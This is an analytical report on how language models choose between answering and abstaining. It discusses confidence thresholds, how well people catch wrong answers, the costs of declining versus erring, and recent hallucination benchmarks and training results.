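Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how many points they would gain or lose on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, correct answers and refusals both scored zero and wrong answers lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, the models refused only 6 to 42% of the questions. When the researchers presented the same choice as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93 to 99% of the time.

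The models could evidently do the risk calculations but did not apply them while answering a question. Wu and colleagues then split the task into three prompts, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer. With 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, which corresponds to t = 0.89, the average GPQA score rose from −3.47 to −1.31. This was a large gain, but refusing every question would still have scored higher. When guessing was worthwhile, splitting the task lowered the average score because the models refused questions they should have guessed at.

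*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the points for each outcome separately. If a correct answer earns α, a wrong answer loses β and an abstention earns γ, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (β + γ)/(α + β). The table compares that threshold with GPT-5 mini's behavior on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure subjects. After each abstention, the researchers required the model to give its best guess, much as in the paired test described earlier.

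| Points for correct / wrong / abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Share of potential errors declined | Share of potential correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never worth answering | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Two scoring rules that are equivalent on paper can lead to very different behaviour. Raising the penalty a hundredfold had almost no effect, while raising the reward for abstaining had a large one, although both changes should have made the model decline almost everything. Even when each abstention earned 40 points, the model gave two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. Wang and colleagues also found that larger penalties barely changed how often models answered.

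Moon's experiments separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the words around it. They cover twelve small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon used the wording from the *Nature* paper at several thresholds, with and without an extra line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained. Moon also tested two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

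| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve, without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the twelve, with the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B, without the line | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4, without the line | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4, with the line | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The extra line accounts for the jump from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75 mentioned earlier. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise abstention.

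With the line, the twelve models already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, so abstention had little room to rise as the threshold increased. That cannot be the whole explanation, because abstention did not rise without the line either, and Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room but changed by only about 3 points. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, a request to be brief cut abstention to 9%, while a line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold led to 55%.

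Moon also checked whether models' decisions on individual questions were consistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one, unless its estimate of its own chances has changed. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst model broke it on 40%.

The models may understand the threshold but not know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The twelve models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They did somewhat better, at 0.182, when there was no question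 attached, much like the models in the gambling test. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded clearly when Moon supplied the probability, but the table shows that this didn't carry over to their decisions about their own answers.

### What this means for open rubrics

These results make scores under an open rubric harder to interpret. At t = 0.75, all twelve of Moon's models scored lower than a model that always abstained would have, but for different reasons. The OLMo 3 versions abstained on about half to two-thirds of the questions and still got too many of the rest wrong. The Tulu 3 versions abstained on only 5 or 6%. A low score can mean that a model does not treat abstaining as an available reply, does not adjust to the threshold, or cannot distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

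A rise in abstention is not proof of success, since a single line of formatting can produce it. Several extra runs would make the result easier to read:

- the same questions with permission to abstain but no threshold, to measure the effect of the wording
- several thresholds in otherwise identical prompts, to see whether coverage falls as t rises
- a count of the questions that a model declines at a low threshold and answers at a higher one
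- a run at t = 0, where the model should always answer

The run at t = 0 also guards against rewarding a model that declines every question. At t = 0.75, a program that could only say "I don't know" would have beaten all four frontier models in the case study and all twelve of Moon's. That program would top a leaderboard with only strict thresholds, but it would score zero at t = 0.

None of this refutes the proposal. Moon's main results come from small models, and the frontier models in the case study did abstain more as t rose. Kalai and colleagues also want to change what developers aim for, so current models failing a test is not a reason to reject it. Still, it is uncertain how easily models would learn to follow a threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 with the rule stated at 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient t = 0.3, which it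 had not seen in training. A version trained at four thresholds did answer fewer questions as t rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But at 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining, and Moon trained this version only once.

For someone who needs dependable behaviour now, the advantage of a cut-off outside the model is that coverage can never rise with t, because the program does the comparison. Scores can still be negative if the confidence estimates are poor, as they were when Moon moved to a new dataset.

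### Who should set the threshold

No single penalty suits every use, because the right amount of caution depends on the evidence behind an answer and on what happens if nobody answers. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a legal complaint. A friend who has only watched lawyer shows should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, particularly if the deadline is close and the person cannot afford a lawyer.

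Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical for a benchmark. They argue that an arbitrary or even random threshold still gives an objective test as long as it appears in the prompt. This seems right for measuring whether a model can adjust its caution, but such a test doesn't show which model a hospital or a law firm should buy.

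It therefore makes sense for benchmark authors to report results at several thresholds and for whoever deploys a model to choose the relevant one. If the model's responses don't change with the threshold, publishing c and i is enough, since readers can apply their own penalty. But if the prompt states the threshold, the model must be run separately for each value of t.

Someone who does not want to choose could average the partial-credit score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a model that has one level of confidence in each answer and follows every threshold exactly, the average works out as

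(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 80% confidence earns (1 + 1 − 0.04)/2 = 0.98, and a wrong one earns (1 + 0 − 0.64)/2 = 0.18. Averaging over thresholds still involves a choice of penalty, because it gives a threshold of 5% as much weight as one of 95%, which few users would want.

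The deployer can estimate t from the costs. If a correct answer is worth B more than no answer, and a wrong answer is worth L less, then t = L/(L + B). Suppose a correct answer saves a worker 5 minutes and a wrong one that nobody notices wastes an hour. The threshold is 60/65, or 92%. If the worker notices a wrong answer at once, it wastes only a minute, so the threshold also depends on how many errors the worker catches:

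| Wrong answers caught | Average cost of a wrong answer | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 minutes | 92% |
| half | 30.5 minutes | 86% |
| 90% | 6.9 minutes | 58% |
| all | 1 minute | 17% |

The table leaves out the time people spend checking correct answers, and that time would make the model less useful overall. Even so, the same model in the same job could need a threshold of 17% or 92%, depending on how well people spot its mistakes.

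## Checking whether people catch the wrong answers

Counting wrong and declined answers separately matters more when people often mistake the wrong answers for correct ones. The breakdown by difficulty is most useful if people are warier of a model's answers to questions that look hard. Several studies have tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers or predict its success.

### What participants accepted in the 2024 study

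Zhou and colleagues ran a second survey, human study S2, in addition to the one they used for their difficulty scale. They recruited participants through Prolific, paid them £9 an hour, and asked them to judge the models' replies, choosing "correct", "avoidant", "incorrect" or "unsure" for each.

The most dangerous mistake a person checking answers can make is to mark a wrong one as correct. The team plotted how often this happened at each level of difficulty, looking for a range where the model was rarely wrong and people caught most of its errors. They found such a range only for addition, where it covered easy problems, and for anagrams, where it was wider.

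Zhou and colleagues attribute this to answers to these two tasks being generally easy to check. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", which has a difficulty of 97, but anyone can confirm that "acknowledgements" uses the same letters. Checking a sum usually means doing it again, which is quick for short numbers and tedious for long ones. That may be why the safe range for additions was narrower. On the locality benchmark, someone who doesn't know the area can't tell a wrong city from a right one.

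Participants could tell which tasks were hard, but they often accepted wrong answers to them. According to the press release from the Universitat Politècnica de València, they did so even though they could say they weren't sure. They also did not reject more answers as tasks got harder, although the models made more errors. This counts against the assumption that people use a task's apparent difficulty to decide whether to trust an answer, at least once they have seen it. They may still use it to decide what to ask, which S2 did not test.

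The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10 and 40% of the time. As worded, that range includes correct answers that participants marked wrong, so it is only a rough estimate of how often people accept wrong answers.

S2 could overstate the problem in practice because most participants were not experts, and a pharmacist would presumably catch more errors about drugs than they would. It could also understate the problem because it asked for a verdict on every reply, whereas a busy user may not check at all. The models date from 2023 or earlier. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published examples from o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these do not show whether people would have noticed the errors.

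Catch rates can change which model is safer. Suppose people accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 70% of wrong answers to medium and hard ones. The invented Models A and C each made 15 errors on 300 questions. People would accept 10 of Model A's errors but only 3 of Model C's, because all of Model C's errors are on easy questions. With the earlier mix of 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard questions, Model A is still safer. Its users would accept a wrong answer to 1.2% of their questions, compared with 2.4% for Model C's users.

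### Judging an answer by its explanation

According to SiliconANGLE (2024), people are bad at spotting wrong answers partly because a chatbot can make those answers look truthful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from the model's explanation. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

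The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's own confidence comes from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants did not see these probabilities.

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
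| PaLM 2 | multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities contained much more information about which answers were wrong, but the models' explanations did not convey it.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so their checking made the final answers slightly worse.

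The conditions were unfavourable to the participants. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and on the short-answer questions they were told not to look anything up. The team had also picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only about 50 to 63% of them right. People with a search engine and some knowledge of the subject should do better.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers less when the model said "I am not sure" than when it said "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting errors with them, scoring 0.54, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty.

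The team then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, for example where "I am not sure" appeared with a low-confidence answer. In this subset, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports counting hedged errors separately from plain ones, since people notice hedges. But it is a simulation using selected ratings, so it doesn't show how people would react to a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

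### What people expect before they ask

Vafa and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when people decide what a model can do. In their survey, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. To find pairs where it did, the team trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. Its predictions suggest that people do so more often after seeing a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

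Difficulty seems to affect some of these revisions. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns do not always hold. People can also wrongly assume that success on a hard question guarantees success on an easy one. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

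To compare models, the team scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. The score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's estimate of its chance of success, and α is the weight on questions the model gets wrong. They divided the total by the highest total possible for that model. Each value of α implies a level of confidence above which a person would use the model. The table shows the scores for three of the eight models.

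| Confidence needed to use the model | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so people may use them for questions the models get wrong.

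The reversal is small, however. At 99%, α is so large that the score is close to 1 minus people's average estimate on the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, only one or two percentage points more than they gave Alpaca. The estimates also come from BERT, not directly from participants, and from only 500 sampled pairs of questions per model.

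Dividing by each model's highest possible total also removes the benefit of making fewer errors. Suppose one model gets 20% of questions wrong and another gets 60% wrong, and people are equally overconfident about both. The second would mislead them about three times as often, even if their scores at 99% were similar. So the result is evidence that people predict GPT-4's failures poorly, but not that they would receive more wrong answers from it.

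*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, also cites research showing that people struggle to make these predictions. It mentions an external assessor, like the one trained on demand ratings, as one alternative. A service could use an assessor to warn users before they rely on an answer, without expecting them to judge the difficulty themselves.

All these surveys used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer errors on many tasks, but the errors that remain could be harder to spot. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues say that people find AI output harder to check as AI systems take on more complex tasks. If so, the surveys' catch rates could be too high for the difficult work people now give to models, though they could be too low for models that state their uncertainty more clearly.

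### When declining does more harm

A model can reduce the number of wrong answers that people miss by declining more questions, but it will also withhold some right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Confidence scores typically separate right and wrong answers only moderately well, at 0.70 to 0.85 on the scale in Steyvers and colleagues' table.

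With 1,000 questions, such a model starts with 750 right and 250 wrong answers. If it gives up half of the right ones, it keeps 375 and can give about 20 wrong answers, for an error rate of 5%. It declines the other 605 questions, including 375 it would have answered correctly and 230 it would have answered wrongly. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times (375/230) as much harm as a right one does good. If users catch half of the wrong answers and those do no harm, an uncaught one has to do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

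Declining also does more harm when the user needs help quickly. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports on an Oxford study of 1,298 people in the UK that tested whether chatbots could help them identify medical conditions. The researchers found that the chatbots gave incorrect and conflicting advice. Declining to name a condition does little harm if the person then calls a doctor, but it could be dangerous if they take the reply as a reason to wait. "I can't tell what this is, but chest pain needs urgent attention" is much more useful than "I can't help with that", although both would count as avoidant if the person had asked which condition they have.

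People may also learn to ignore a model that often declines to answer, or switch to one that always answers. Errors can drive users away too. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes how people who find out that a reassuring system is bluffing can suddenly turn against it. The surveys can't show which effect is larger, because they did not follow people over weeks of use. Someone testing a service could compare the two effects by recording whether users return after a declined question and after an error they noticed.

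### Estimating the cost for one use

The cost of a wrong answer has to come from the people who will use the model, doing the job they will use it for. A small trial could work like this:

1. Collect typical questions and the model's replies, and establish which replies are right.
2. Give them to intended users, with the tools and time they would normally have. Keep the share of wrong answers realistic, because people may check more carefully if they notice many errors.
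3. Record which answers they accept and how long they spend checking, separately for each level of difficulty.
4. Estimate the cost of a wrong answer that nobody notices, and of having to do without an answer.

Suppose a company's staff use a model to answer questions about travel rules. Looking up an answer by hand takes 10 minutes, and an unnoticed error takes 2 hours to fix. Staff spend m minutes checking each answer and catch a share q of the wrong ones. When they catch an error, they look up the answer by hand, as they would have without the model. A right answer therefore saves 10 − m minutes, and a wrong one wastes m + (1 − q) × 120 minutes on average.

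| Type of check | Time | Wrong answers caught | Saved by a right answer | Lost to a wrong answer | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 10% | 10 minutes | 108 minutes | 92% |
| Quick read | 1 minute | 40% | 9 minutes | 73 minutes | 89% |
| Comparison with the rules | 6 minutes | 95% | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 75% |

In the first row, the 10% of errors that staff catch are the obvious ones. Comparing every answer with the rules catches most errors but takes more than half the time that a right answer saves.

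Suppose the company can choose between two versions of the model. Out of 100 questions, the eager version gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The cautious version gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and declines 40. The table shows the total time each saves compared with looking up every answer by hand.

| Type of check | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1,360 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Quick read | −740 minutes | 130 minutes |
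| Comparison with the rules | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |

The cautious version is better in every row. Without careful checking, the eager version wastes time overall, despite its higher accuracy.

These figures include only the 10 minutes of staff time needed to look up an answer by hand. If a traveller is waiting at an airport, the delay also matters, whether the model declined to answer or staff caught an error. With careful checking, the eager version becomes better once each delay counts as much as about 3 extra minutes of staff time. With no checking, the threshold is about 36 minutes. An urgent job can therefore justify a less cautious model, but mainly when people check its answers well.

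Staff will also reject some right answers. If they reject one in ten of these while comparing answers with the rules, the average time saved by a right answer falls from 4 minutes to 3. The eager version then saves no time, and the cautious one saves 105 minutes.

Estimating the catch rate takes a reasonably large sample of wrong answers. If staff catch 19 out of 20, the estimate is 95%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 76% to 99%. Across that range, the threshold for the careful check falls from 90% to 64%. A trial with 100 questions and a 5% error rate would include only five wrong answers, so staff may need to be tested in a longer trial or with some known errors added, although the added errors could make them more watchful than usual.

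## What recent models show

Developers and testing companies now publish the shares of correct, avoided and wrong answers for many models released since the 2024 study, but they rarely break them down by difficulty. The results are therefore good evidence on whether models have become more willing to decline, but not on whether users can trust them with easy questions.

### SimpleQA since 2025

In OpenAI's blog post on why models make things up, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher under any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

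GPT-5-thinking-mini appears to be the model that other reports call GPT-5-mini. If so, this is one of three measurements of the same pair. The second is the set of figures at the start of this report, and the third comes from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Each cell gives the correct, avoidant and incorrect shares, in that order.

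| Measurement | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blog post | 22 / 52 / 26 | 24 / 1 / 75 | 0.04 |
| Kalai and colleagues' later run | 16.0 / 63.2 / 20.8 | 20.6 / 2.6 / 76.8 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 17.3 / 59.6 / 23.1 | 23.0 / 3.5 / 73.5 | 0.11 |

The share of questions that GPT-5-mini declined varies by 11 percentage points across the three measurements, presumably because the teams used different prompts, settings or questions. In all three, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5-mini and roughly three to four times as many wrong ones.

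Haas and colleagues tested 13 models. They report accuracy and the share of questions attempted, and the difference is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 43.6% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 43.7% | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 0.7% | 47.7% | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 3.0% | 62.6% | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 16.3% | 28.3 |
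| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 66.1% | 21.4% | 18.7 |

How often models declined to answer varied widely by developer. Anthropic's two models declined about two-thirds of the questions, while the larger models from Google and OpenAI answered nearly all of them.

The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy, or 2c / (1 + c + i). It is lenient towards guessing, because answering one more question raises F1 on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on average, and for Claude Opus 4 the threshold is 14%.

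Opus 4 scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 points. But both models score below zero at penalties that high, because only 54% of the answers Opus 4 gave and 56% of those Gemini gave were right. Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers, but its answers were about as likely to be wrong as Gemini's.

### How to read the AA-Omniscience scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, keeps a more up-to-date comparison. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language-model agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters them for difficulty and ambiguity. The prompt tells each model to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

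Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" covers replies such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. If p is the share of partially correct replies, the two main scores are

index = 100 × (c − i)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index charges 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the same as ultracrepidarianism, if partial answers count as avoidant. It is a share of the responses that were not correct, so it has to be converted to find out how often a user would receive a wrong answer:

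i = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Wrong answers therefore made up 86% of the 43% of responses that were not correct, or 37% of all responses.

The news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of the answers. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the share of all questions it answered wrongly is 0.46 × 0.88, or about 40%.

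The table converts the published scores of several models. Any two of the three scores determine the third, so some rows use accuracy and the index instead of accuracy and the hallucination rate. "Neither" includes partial answers, and rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Incorrect | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
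| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | version 1.1, late 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | version 1.1, late 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

When the benchmark came out, a program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested. By September 2026, the leading models scored in the forties. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from that month ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. Astra is not among the three models listed with the highest accuracy, so its accuracy was at most 65% and its share of wrong answers at most about 21%, well below GPT-5.5's 37% on the same version of the benchmark.

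Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. By the same reasoning, wrong answers made up at most about 18% of Opus 5.5's responses. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers, so it scores higher than Fable 5.1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5.

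Leaked questions probably do not explain the high scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it is cautious, even if it knows little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its index was below the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

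The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves, which can distort a ranking that uses it. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking weights accuracy on this benchmark at 10% and the "non-hallucination rate" at 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to half of the questions in its "neither" column, so that its answers were 73% correct, 22% incorrect and 5% neither. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%. If the ranking simply adds the two weighted percentages, the model's score would fall by about 0.14 points, even though it knew more and made no additional errors. Using the share of wrong answers, i, instead of the hallucination rate would avoid this.

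### Benchmarks without easy questions

These results are for hard questions only. SimpleQA was already designed to be hard, and Haas and colleagues also removed questions that all the leading models answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, and in version 1.1 of their benchmark they dropped the ones that had become too easy. They publish scores by subject and, for software questions, by programming language, but not by difficulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from facts that many users have shown interest in, but keeps only the questions that remain challenging for models.

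Researchers filter out easy questions because a question that every model gets right can't help rank them. But users are least likely to check the answers to easy questions. The invented Model C from the start of this report would do well on all of these benchmarks. It gave 40 correct answers and no wrong ones to 100 hard questions, for an index of 40 and a hallucination rate of zero. Model A would score 14, with a rate of 7.5%, even though it made one error on the easy questions and Model C made 15.

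The best evidence on easy questions is still the model errors that Vendrow and colleagues found on older benchmarks. They had to check the answer keys first, because on easy questions the keys are wrong about as often as good models are.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 easy questions, and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model answers those 20 correctly, so the grader marks it wrong, and it makes 10 real errors on the other 980. The reported error rate is 3%, three times the true rate of 1%. But a reader who assumes that all 30 errors are faults in the key will miss the 10 real ones, which is roughly what happened with the older benchmarks.

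Keeping only the questions that the model failed raises the share of bad questions from 2% of the original set to two-thirds, or 20 of the 30 that remain. Haas and colleagues may have had this problem. They had repeatedly favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, and when they later compared sources, they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) as ambiguous or inconsistent. Wei and colleagues estimated a figure of 3% for SimpleQA as a whole. The two figures use different standards, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

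Faulty answer keys can also hide errors. If the person who wrote the key copied a mistake from a website, a model that learned the same mistake will get credit for it. Checking only the answers marked wrong won't reveal this, so researchers should also check a sample of those marked right. When a key marks correct answers wrong, it inflates the error rate of a model that answers every question more than that of a cautious model, which declines some of the badly labelled questions.

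### Training that makes errors more confident

The 2024 study found that models with further training declined to answer less often than raw ones, but it could not show which part of the training was responsible. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a related question in smaller open models, using 22,267 factual questions to compare five raw models with versions further trained to follow instructions. It measured confidence in an answer as the average probability the model gave to each successive piece of the text, and counted an error as confident when this average was at least 95%.

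| Model | Confident errors, raw | Confident errors, further trained | Error rate among confident answers, raw | Error rate among confident answers, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

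Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after further training. This is partly because the further-trained models were confident about two to four times as many answers, right and wrong. The error rate among confident answers, calculated here from the reported counts, became three to ten times as high. That is still a serious problem for anyone using a confidence cut-off. If a developer had withheld every answer with less than 95% confidence, about one in 30 of the remaining answers would have been wrong with the raw models, and one in four with some of the further-trained models.

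When asked each question ten more times, the trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases, so asking again would miss most of these errors.

The study doesn't count abstentions separately, so it can't show whether the trained models declined more or less often. It does break down errors on PopQA, one of its two question sets, by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, which are a rough proxy for difficulty. Confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 views, which are fairly obscure subjects where a user might at least expect mistakes.

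Huang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to changes inside the models rather than to the chat format of the prompts, but their own figures are less clear. When they gave the trained models the same plain prompts as the raw ones, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B, and from 637 to 108 for an older LLaMA model. The raw versions had 63, 92 and 18. So the changes inside the models account for about half of the increase in the first case, a third in the second and a seventh in the third. (Counts for the same model also differ between the paper's tables, so all of these sizes are rough.)

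One likely cause is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δ measure how much further the training has pushed the model towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))),

where β is a positive constant. Training tries to make the loss smaller, and a larger Δ always does so. The pressure to prefer one answer more strongly therefore never quite stops, even if the model has no knowledge that would tell it which answer is true.

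Huang and colleagues capped βΔ, with a lower cap where the original model was unsure. The cap helped most against overtraining. After one pass through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,591 confident errors with the cap and 1,630 without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 without it.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also finds that DPO and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, make Qwen3-4B's confidence less accurate. Training the same model to imitate correct answers left its confidence well calibrated. The DPO set-up may have contributed to the worse calibration, because the rejected response for open questions was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer answering to saying nothing.

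Imitation doesn't reliably teach a model to decline, though. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tests models on questions, including some that have no answer, about dates and periods. Models that learned by imitation declined fewer answerable questions but also fewer unanswerable ones, even when the training examples included abstentions. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on the easier of two question sets. On the harder set, where caution was most needed, it did worse, and the model answered many more questions that it should have declined. This is one of the few recent results split by difficulty.

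### Rewarding "I don't know"

During training, developers can also reward a model for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r that they varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct, avoidant and incorrect responses after training.

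| Reward r | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

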